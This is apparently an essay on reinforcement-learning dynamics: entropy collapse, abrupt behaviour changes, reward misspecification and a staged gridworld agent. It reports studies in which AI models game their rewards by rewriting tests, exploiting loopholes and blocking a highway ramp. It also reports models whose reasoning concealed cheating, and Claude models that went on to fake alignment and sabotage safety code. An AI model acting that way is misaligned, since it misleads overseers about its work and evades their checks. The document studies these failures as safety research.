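Tracking strategies directly would be too expensive during training, so Huang, Xu and Li propose a cheaper measure, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index*:

index = |sum of all *v*ᵢ|² / sum of all |*v*ᵢ|²

Here *v*ᵢ lists how the log-probability of answer *i* responds to the scores the model gives to possible next words. The index is about 1 when the answers in a group have nothing in common and equals the number of answers when all the *v*ᵢ are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, which is three standard deviations above normal in measurements on two models before reinforcement learning. With 16 answers in a group, this corresponds to an average similarity between pairs of less than 0.001, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

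In one plotted GRPO run, the index passed the alarm level early, well before its final surge and the drop in accuracy, so developers would have had time to respond. But an alarm this sensitive mainly detects that training has left its starting state and gives little information about when accuracy will drop.

Their third theorem explains why a fixed KL penalty may not help. It follows from the KL-regularized softmax. If the best strategy starts with probability *q*, the optimal policy gives it a share of at least 1 − ε once

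reward gap / β ≥ ln[(1 − *q*)(1 − ε) / (*q*ε)]

If a model starts with four equally likely strategies, the best one gets 95% of the probability when its lead reaches 4.0β, and 99% when it reaches 5.7β. With β at 0.001, a lead of 0.004 is enough for 95%. The thresholds are larger under the forward KL penalty and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon penalty, but a lead of 15β is enough for 95% under either.

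The theorem assumes that each strategy has a fixed reward, that one is strictly best, and that the reference policy gives every strategy some probability. If two strategies both solve a problem every time, the gap between their rewards is zero and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem describes the end result of perfect training, as does the formula it comes from.

### When the best action changes late in training

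A nearly deterministic policy can keep choosing an action long after another has become better. As in Geodesic's toy model, training barely reinforces a better action if the agent almost never tries it.

Suppose an agent starts out choosing evenly between actions A and B, and A pays 1 more. After some amount of training the payoffs swap, so that B pays 1 more. An argmax policy would switch immediately. The trained agent instead retraces its path, and needs exactly as long to return to even odds as it spent moving away from them:

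| Training before the swap (time units) | Share of B at the swap | Further time until B reaches 1% | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 46 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 946 | 108 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,946 | 108 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 99,946 | 108 |

More training on the old payoffs delays the switch but doesn't slow it once it starts. After 10,000 units of that training, the behavior stays almost constant for about another 10,000 and then reverses within roughly 100. Someone who saw only the behavior would probably look for a cause near the reversal, although the cause was a change in payoffs long before.

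An entropy bonus shortens the delay because it limits how far apart the learned scores can get. At a temperature of 0.2, for example, the log-odds would not exceed 5, so the probability of B would never fall below about 0.7% and the agent would discover the swap much sooner.

When answers are sampled, the delay also depends on chance. Xu and colleagues generated 256 answers per step, a typical number. If a behavior occurs once in 20,000 answers, as B does in the third row, it appears about once every 78 steps. Something similar may already happen in reasoning models. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) points out that while training makes a model solve some problems more reliably, it may concentrate the model's probability on faulty reasoning for others. The correct approach would earn more reward on those problems, but the model seldom tries it. Reversing a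 reward late in a training run and timing the response would test the prediction more directly.

### Keeping entropy up

Verma tried the obvious remedy, a fixed entropy bonus, but could not find a setting that worked, despite the method's strong theoretical guarantees. With a small bonus, entropy still collapsed, and with a large one, the model wrote incoherent text to get the bonus. The pressure toward collapse also changed during training, so a bonus that suited one stage did not suit later ones. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by raising the bonus in small steps whenever entropy was below a target and lowering it whenever entropy was above the target.

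Other methods change which updates the model receives. GRPO normally stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than 20%. That limit matters mostly for rare words, since a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% has no room to rise by 20% anyway. *Clip-higher* raises the limit to 28%, and in Jin and colleagues' runs this made entropy increase during training. Cui and colleagues instead target the words that contribute most to the covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* leaves some of these words out of the update, and *KL-Cov* penalizes changes to them. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a training library, gives average scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven mathematics tests:

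| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.8% |
| With Clip-higher | 47.2% |
| With Clip-Cov | 50.3% |
| With KL-Cov | 52.2% |

For a seven-billion-parameter model, the improvement over GRPO was only about two points. Verma also found Clip-higher insufficient alone, and settled on Clip-Cov.

Xu and colleagues estimate how much each word's update raises or lowers entropy, then strengthen one group of updates and weaken the other until their total effects cancel. For example, if the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, they multiply the decreases by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, similarly reweight words by their estimated effect on entropy. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) goes further and lets developers choose a curve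 for entropy to follow, as they already do for the learning rate.

Huang, Xu and Li preserve strategies instead of entropy. Another model suggests four methods for each training problem, and a penalty keeps any one of them from growing much faster than the rest. Together, these changes raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the 2026 competition from 43.3% to 56.7% and stopped it from collapsing. Suggesting methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement.

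In 2023, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn proposed changing the update rule. Ordinary training keeps raising the best action's score because it compares each reward with the average. Turner and Einhorn instead compare it with the agent's estimate of the reward for that action. Once the estimate is accurate, the difference is zero and the score stops changing. In the simplest case, each update adjusts only the score of the action taken, and the total adjustment is proportional to that action's reward. The agent then ends with a softmax policy over rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform start and equal learning rates for scores and estimates, it chooses the better action 73% of the time. A small change in reward would therefore cause only a small change in the final policy. The proposal works well in small examples, but their results with neural networks were mixed.

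More entropy is not always better. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that entropy was consistently rising when reward collapsed. Suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that lowered it hastened the collapse in vulnerable runs. This need not contradict Huang, Xu and Li, since a model could settle on one strategy while its choice of individual words becomes more random. But developers can't treat either high or low average entropy as a sign of safety.

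A fall in entropy may simply mean that the model has learned something. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, counts a fall as a collapse only if reward has also stopped improving. After a collapse, training resumes from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

### Random words and random decisions

A model with low entropy per word can still make different decisions on different runs. At an average of 0.07 nats per word, a text of 1,000 words has a total entropy of 70 nats, the same as a uniform choice among about 10³⁰ texts. The decision can also stay the same when the wording varies. In Foster's experiments, reasoning models wrote hundreds of randomly sampled words and then chose the same letter every time.

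Average entropy also combines words that matter with words that don't. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the average may fall because a model makes fewer errors, uses more standard formatting or has lost valid ways to solve a problem. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", have higher entropy than others. A model might therefore be almost deterministic over most of a text but still have high entropy at the few points that determine what it does.

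The smoothing claim concerns the entropy of the decision itself, which *ENVS* (2026) comes closer to measuring in agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. The researchers sampled eight actions in each of 54 situations held out of training and computed entropy over the type of action and its position on the screen. An agent trained by reinforcement learning had lower entropy than the model it started from, so the loss of randomness extended beyond wording. Eight samples are too few to reveal rare actions, though, since an action with a probability of 1% would be missing 92% of the time.

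Rare, weighty decisions are a harder case because they may not appear in training. Reward can't directly reduce randomness in choices the model never faces, so any loss of randomness there has to carry over from other tasks. Jin and colleagues found that entropy also fell on prompts unlike the training data, but by less than on familiar ones. In the o3 experiment, even the late checkpoint sometimes broke its promise and sometimes kept it under either belief. This hints that some randomness remains, but it doesn't show whether the checkpoint would vary if it faced exactly the same situation repeatedly. A test of determinism in weighty decisions would have to repeat each situation many times, at several checkpoints, and vary the stakes.

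Jin and colleagues also found that training raised the probabilities a model assigned to both its correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the difference between them. This overconfidence was worse in models with lower entropy. A model that has become nearly deterministic in an important decision may therefore make the wrong choice as consistently as it would the right one.

### Sampling temperature after training

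At a sampling temperature of zero, any model always picks the most probable next word, however much entropy it kept during training. The resulting decision can differ from the one the model makes most often when sampled at temperature 1. Suppose a model begins its reply to a request with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% and "Sure" 25%. At temperature 1 it agrees to 60% of such requests, but at temperature zero it always refuses, because agreement is split between two words.

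Temperature zero also makes repeated tests uninformative. Every run of the same prompt gives the same reply, apart from small numerical differences, so testers have to vary the prompt or read the model's probabilities directly.

Intermediate temperatures change rare behaviors the most. If a behavior depends on one word with a probability of 1%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which reduces the probability to about 0.01%. A developer who tests at 0.5 and releases the model at 1 would see the behavior about a hundred times as often as in testing.

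Raising the sampling temperature during training is less effective. *STARE* (2026) notes that this only delays entropy collapse, probably because training can enlarge the differences between the model's scores enough to offset the higher temperature. Raising the temperature after training restores some variety, but mostly among words that still have an appreciable probability. A word with a probability of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand at temperature 2, and many wrong words also become more likely.

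## Agents that learned to exploit a faulty reward

Training can leave a model nearly deterministic, but that doesn't show that its behavior will change abruptly as it becomes more capable. The best-known evidence for abrupt changes comes from agents with faulty rewards. Designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a *proxy reward* that is easier to measure. An agent that hacks its reward raises the proxy but lowers the *true reward*, which represents what the designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine proxy rewards. With four of them, behavior seemed to change suddenly as agents became more capable.

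### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan and colleagues trained agents on a proxy reward in four simulations, then scored them on the true reward. In one simulation, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway. In another, it tightens or relaxes a city's social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The other two are the Atari game Riverraid and a model of a diabetic patient who needs insulin.

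| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for accelerating | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
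| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Yes | No |

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" defines a phase transition as a threshold at which the proxy reward rises rapidly, the true reward drops rapidly, and the agent's behavior changes qualitatively. The paper's main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. It also tested three other measures in one simulation each. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward along with the proxy, then lowered it. Giving the cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true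 reward slightly.

The clearest transition involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, which can raise the average speed. For example, if 20 cars would all travel at 18 meters per second after the last one merges, but the other 19 could travel at 20 if it stayed on the ramp, then stopping it raises the average from 18 to 19, even though that car never completes its commute. Pan and colleagues labeled 23 policies for this proxy, 16 as acceptable and 7 as problematic.

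In this example the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so a careful designer might have noticed the problem. In the other settings they were positively correlated, usually strongly, even where larger networks hacked the reward.

### Did behavior jump, or only change steeply?

All four transitions occurred in agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that trains a stochastic policy, so random choice didn't prevent them. PPO can include an entropy bonus, but Pan and colleagues don't give a value for it, and they took most of their settings from each simulation's original code.

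The insulin agent is more informative. It was trained with soft actor–critic, which always rewards entropy, and its true reward fell without a phase transition, as the smoothing claim predicts. But an agent can also raise an insulin dose a little at a time, so even a perfect maximizer might have changed gradually, as in Wang and Huang's model of divided effort. Training the same agent with and without the entropy bonus would distinguish between these explanations.

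The small number of networks also limits what the results can show. Pan and colleagues published labeled policies for five settings, with 10 to 23 policies in each. If these were evenly spaced over the range of sizes, each network would be 1.2 to 2.8 times as large as the one before. A smooth transition that took a doubling in size could therefore fall between two networks of neighboring sizes. Pan and colleagues marked the transitions on their plots without testing whether a steep curve fit as well as a step. They also left out policies they found hard to label, which are the ones a gradual transition would produce.

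Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted network. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% in at least one setting; random guessing would score 50%.

### Switching to a known option and discovering a new one

Every network in these experiments learned from scratch, so the abrupt change has two possible explanations. The smaller networks might have tried both blocking the ramp and merging during training and settled on merging, while the larger ones settled on blocking. Or the smaller networks might never have discovered the blocking policy. A policy that always brakes is so simple that the small networks could probably have represented it, and it earned more proxy reward, which suggests that their training failed to find it.

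Randomness affects switching between options differently from discovering a new one. An agent *switches* when the payoff gap changes between two options it already tries often enough to compare. The softmax formula describes this case, and a higher temperature makes the change more gradual. An agent *discovers* an option when it starts to use one it had practically never tried. Before then, the payoff gap can be large without affecting training.

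If each attempt has a probability *q* of hitting on the new option, then

probability of finding it in *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* ≈ 1 − exp(−*qN*)

With *q* at one in a million, an agent has a 10% chance of finding the option within 100,000 attempts, a 63% chance within a million, and a 95% chance within three million. Across many training runs, the share that have found it therefore rises gradually with the number of attempts, but each run either has found it or hasn't. More randomness usually leads an agent to find the option sooner, so an entropy bonus can speed up the discovery of a harmful strategy, even though it would make a later switch to that strategy more gradual.

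Capability can change *q* enormously. If a strategy requires 20 particular yes-or-no choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random finds it about once in a million attempts, while an agent that understands the strategy can try it on purpose.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It gives conditions under which an agent that perfectly maximizes a misspecified reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. One example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acts at random, it is unlikely even to get a change to the code accepted. The random agent is safe because it is incompetent, so a capable agent with a little randomness in its choices wouldn't necessarily be safe.

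### Smooth harm from a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found no such jumps when language models were optimized against a learned reward. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

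They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between them. Two formulas described the average gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

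reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α represents the benefit of optimizing and β the growing harm. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to rule out a transition at other sizes.

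A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in *d* fit those results about as well, so the smoothness is better established than the exact formula.

One reason for the smoothness is that best-of-n involves no discovery beyond what the original model can already write. It only selects among that model's answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimization as a selection of this kind, in which the true quality of the available answers follows a bell curve. They prove that

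gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where σ is the spread in quality, *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of comparisons, a *K* of 2 allows a gain of at most 2σ, and a *K* of 8 allows at most 4σ. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

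The smooth curves are averages over many questions, however. On a single question, best-of-n is an argmax over the sampled answers, and its choice jumps whenever a new answer gets a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues give an example in which they asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water:

| Answers sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.52 |
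| 3 | A leaking pipe | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.55 |

The proxy score never fell, but the choice changed from the right answer to a tornado. A smooth average can hide many such jumps, and it would give little warning of a jump on one important question.

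Gao and colleagues also warn that the ability to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which their models lacked, might cause phase changes that break their trends.

### Language models that find a way to cheat

Recent language models can cheat deliberately. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating the discovery of an exploit from the switch to using it. The task is to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test program, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

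Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them, fewer than 200. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. But several started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of these eventually cheated in over 96% of their solutions.

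The reward for cheating was the same with and without the examples, so a change in reward can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning in general can't explain it either, because when Khalifa and colleagues repeated the procedure without the cheating examples on one of the two worst models, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the problems. Evidently, the model had rarely or never tried cheating before, and the examples made it cheat often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. The examples didn't have this effect on every model, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing them.

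Once a model had learned to cheat, ordinary sampling noise did little to reduce how often it cheated. One model cheated in 96% of its solutions at a sampling temperature of 0 and in 85% at a temperature of 1. For another model, which had found its cheat unaided, the rates were 61% and 60%.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which describes experiments with about 750 coding problems, also suggests that the main obstacle to cheating is discovering how to do it. Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for ways to cheat. In other work, EleutherAI notes that a training run is very unlikely to produce a model that cheats if cheating is rare enough compared with the number of answers in the run.

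### When cheating takes over

When cheating becomes common depends on more than how often a model cheats at the start. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that developers should treat reward hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) supports this view with 325 training runs of two small Qwen3 models on coding problems. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version that was easy to pass.

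Deng and colleagues define the onset of cheating as the first step at which a model cheats in at least half of its answers. Some models that cheated more at the start reached this point later than models that cheated less. Onset also came earlier when developers gave the model easy problems first, perhaps because honest solutions to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with cheating.

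Sampling more answers to each problem could also bring the onset forward, as expected if discovering the cheat matters. With 64 answers per problem instead of the usual 16, a rare cheat turns up four times as often per step.

Chance also made a large difference to when cheating began. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training set-ups ten times with the larger model. When they used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five, they were off by 24% on average. A developer who sees no cheating up to a given step in one run can't assume that another run with the same set-up would also have none by that step.

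They did better with a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the softmax probabilities of a correct answer, a cheating answer and any other answer. At each simulated step, it samples some answers and raises or lowers the scores behind those probabilities according to the rewards. It also learns how cheating on one problem spreads to others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%.

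In the simulator, cheating takes over through repeated small updates to a softmax policy, with no threshold at which the model's behavior changes. The growth in o3's training is similar, though its curves look like jumps. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose problem orders that delayed the onset of cheating by an average of 97%. But it requires earlier runs in which someone has already identified the cheat, so it can't be used to predict when a strategy that nobody has seen will take over.

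### Signs of cheating before it starts

A model may be able to explain how to cheat long before it cheats regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on tests that had three loopholes. One was to return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the replies.

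| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model can tell whether solutions are correct | 27 |
| Model can predict what the tests accept | 47 |
| Model can explain how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Model cheats in at least 25% of its solutions | 164 |

The first three dates depend on the threshold that Beigi and colleagues chose for each score. Their stronger evidence comes from comparing checkpoints that cheated equally often, and so would have looked equally safe from behavior alone. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that scored high on all three kinds of question cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that scored low.

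Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training, which is close to the test needed to check the smoothing claim. At step 180, when the model was cheating about 40% of the time, they began rewarding each solution by the share of a complete set of tests it passed. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes as well as before. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests, and cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

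The higher starting rate explains only part of this difference. Going from 3% to 25% raises the log-odds by 2.4. At the same pace, a behavior that took 164 steps to reach 25% would have had to start at a rate of about seven in a billion, too rare for the model to have found it by chance in a run of this length. Cheating must therefore have grown more slowly the first time, either because the model was still discovering the loopholes or because training reinforces rare behavior slowly. Once the model had found the loopholes, its behavior responded quickly to the change in reward, though over tens of steps instead of in one jump.

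Closing individual loopholes had a similar result. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three, the model moved to the third, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its cheating 60 steps later. The model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. Developers might therefore get some warning by regularly asking a model about loopholes, provided they know which ones to ask about. Reading the model's reasoning would have given less warning, because it left out about a third of the understanding of loopholes that direct questions revealed.

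### From cheating to broader misbehavior

Learning to cheat on code can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues describe experiments by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which Claude models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models later behaved in ways that were not part of those tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code written for safety research.

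Beigi and colleagues also found that checkpoints that understood the loopholes better gave misaligned answers more often to questions unrelated to code. Understanding of the loopholes explained 77% of the variation between checkpoints. The two could be correlated without one causing the other, since both rose during training, but understanding began to rise about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did.

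*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes runs in which the model cheated while its written reasoning described genuinely solving the problem, which complicates monitoring a model's reasoning. Misalignment was more common in runs without a training penalty, where the model reasoned openly about the cheat.

Narrow training can have such broad effects even without reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad financial advice, for example, may start giving harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The training examples show the model what to do, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error. An abrupt change in the model's behavior would therefore be harder to reconcile with the smoothing claim than the sudden discovery of a cheat.

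Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported such a change in 2025. They fine-tuned a model by adjusting only a very small set of added parameters, and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

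To look for a transition inside the model, they compared the direction the added parameters moved over the previous five steps with their direction over the next five. The direction turned suddenly near step 200 of the first phase, but this didn't match the change in the model's answers, and no similar turn appeared in the later phases. (The answers that Rao and colleagues cite for this comparison seem to come from a version with more added parameters, which makes the mismatch less conclusive.) An abrupt change in parameters therefore doesn't reliably show when behavior changes.

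The way they measured behavior could also make a gradual change look abrupt. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a coherent answer counted as misaligned if its rating was below 30. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls steadily:

| Average rating | Answers rated below 30 |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2% |
| 45 | 16% |
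| 30 | 50% |

The average rating falls by 15 points at each step, but most of the increase in misaligned answers comes in the last step. Plotting the average as well would show whether the answers had been getting worse all along.

The recovery from misalignment looked even more abrupt, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the safe and risky answers similar in length. Before that change, the safe answers were much longer. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice made misaligned answers drop sharply, and the model stayed aligned when it was trained on risky advice again. After the change, risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

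## A gridworld agent that learned its rules of thumb in stages

Agents that exploit a faulty reward do so because training reinforced whatever earned more. But in the heuristics version of the smoothing claim, a trained agent follows rules of thumb instead of comparing payoffs, so a small change in payoffs should leave most of its behavior unchanged.

### Why heuristics might keep behavior steady

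Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the best-known version of this idea, *shard theory*, to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. The overview *Shard Theory* describes how shards can become linked. A small child who has enjoyed red lollipops learns to reach for bright red disks. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

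Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. This doesn't in itself make reward the network's goal.
2. Different situations strengthen different computations, so the trained network holds many rules, each active in its own context.
3. After training, the network acts on whichever rules the situation activates. It never computes the payoff gap, so a change in payoffs has no effect on what it does.
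4. If training continues under the new payoffs, it alters the rules for the situations where payoffs changed and leaves the rest mostly alone.

Supporters conclude that alignment comes in degrees, and that even partial success at giving an AI good values would be worth a lot.

The third step predicts no response at all, so the claim that behavior changes gradually when training continues depends on the fourth. That step assumes the rules are largely independent. If an agent had 100 independent rules that each covered 1% of situations, replacing one would change its behavior in 1% of situations. But a network stores all its rules in the same parameters, so training could replace many of them together.

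### An agent that looks for cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes an agent simple enough to check this. The agent, a "mouse", moves up, down, left or right on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, minus about 2% for each extra step. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agent is a neural network that starts with random parameters, chooses moves with a softmax, and learns by plain policy gradient.

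The mouse and the cheese can occupy only 14,520 combinations of cells, so the researchers could calculate the agent's *regret* exactly. Regret is the best possible average reward minus the average reward the agent gets. In a typical run, regret stayed nearly constant for a long time, dropped quickly, stayed nearly constant again, and dropped once more. Each plateau corresponded to a different policy.

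The researchers also estimated each policy's complexity, using a measure called the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, it measures how precisely training has to set the network's parameters to produce the policy. A simple policy survives many small changes to the parameters, while a complex one doesn't. Complexity rose sharply whenever regret fell, and its averages over 25 runs were:

| Policy | Episodes in which the agent reaches the cheese | Complexity |
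|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 45% | 30 |
| Go to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 58% | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 100% | 328 |

(The percentages follow from the geometry of the grid. For example, a mouse heading for the corner can pick up a randomly placed cheese on the way in 29% of cases.)

These policies look like heuristics, and the softmax kept the agent's choices random in principle, yet its behavior changed in stages. It is less certain how abrupt the changes were. The researchers call them "relatively rapid" compared with the plateaus, but they spaced their checkpoints increasingly far apart, which makes late changes harder to time. They also chose the main experiment's settings because these most often produced both transitions. When the agent discounted later rewards less and the cheese was more often in a random cell,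 it skipped the corner-seeking policy.

The timing of the first transition varied smoothly with the settings. To within about 9%, the agent began to seek the corner after

training steps = −180 + 688 × (share of random placements) + 15.1 / (1 − discount factor)

With random placement in half of the episodes, this gives 919 steps at a discount factor of 0.98 and 1,674 steps at 0.99. A developer who stopped training at step 1,200 would get an agent that looks for cheese on its way to the corner in one case and one that ignores the cheese in the other. So a smooth change in timing can produce an abrupt difference between finished agents.

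Whether anyone would notice a transition depends on the test. If testers always put the cheese in the corner, the second and third policies would both look perfect, even though the change from one to the other affects 42% of training episodes.

### When a simple policy gives way to a complex one

The researchers explain the stages with *singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. The theory describes an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of the parameters at once. After *n* episodes, it gives each setting a weight proportional to exp(−*n* × regret). Settings with low regret gain weight as *n* grows, but a simple policy has a head start because many more settings produce it. The *free energy* of a policy combines the two effects:

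free energy = *n* × regret + complexity × ln *n*

The learner puts most of its weight on the policy with the lowest free energy. Since *n* grows much faster than ln *n*, complexity matters more early on and regret matters more later. A complex policy with lower regret takes over from a simple one when

*n* × (regret difference) > (complexity difference) × ln *n*

Suppose the complex policy has 0.01 less regret and 10 more complexity. The switch then comes when *n*/ln *n* reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 episodes. The log-odds of the complex policy are 0.01*n* − 10 ln *n*, which gives:

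| Episodes | Log-odds | Weight on the complex policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −35.2 | less than one in a trillion |
| 8,000 | −9.9 | 0.005% |
| 8,600 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 9,118 | 0 | 50% |
| 9,630 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 99.96% |

The simple policy dominates for 8,600 episodes, then loses almost all its weight over the next 1,000 or so. Both policies' regret and complexity stay constant throughout.

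The same formula shows how the learner responds to payoffs. For a fixed number of episodes *n*, the log-odds rise by *n* for each unit of regret difference, so 1/*n* acts as a temperature. After 9,118 episodes, raising the regret difference from 0.0095 to 0.0105 moves the weight on the complex policy from 1% to 99%, while raising it from 0.005 to 0.006 has no visible effect. Most payoff changes therefore have little effect, which is close to what the heuristics argument predicts, but near the threshold a change of a thousandth replaces almost the whole policy. More training lowers the temperature and makes the response to payoffs sharper.

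The theory predicts the order of the policies correctly but not their timing. Between the agent's first two policies, complexity rises by 96 and regret falls by roughly 0.15. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the idealized learner would switch within 6,000 episodes. The real agent ran 9,600 episodes per training step and took around 1,000 steps to switch, more than a thousand times as long. The formula also depends on the scale of the rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to real training.

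A real agent has to find a better policy by trying it, whereas the idealized learner considers every policy from the start. A mouse that has learned to move up or left seldom discovers what it could gain by moving right. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, report an experiment with the same agent that suggests this difference matters. They removed about 20 of the 14,520 starting positions from training. In these positions, the cheese is next to the corner, and a corner-seeking mouse that starts along the wall ends up one step from the cheese. A single chance move right or down then earns the reward.

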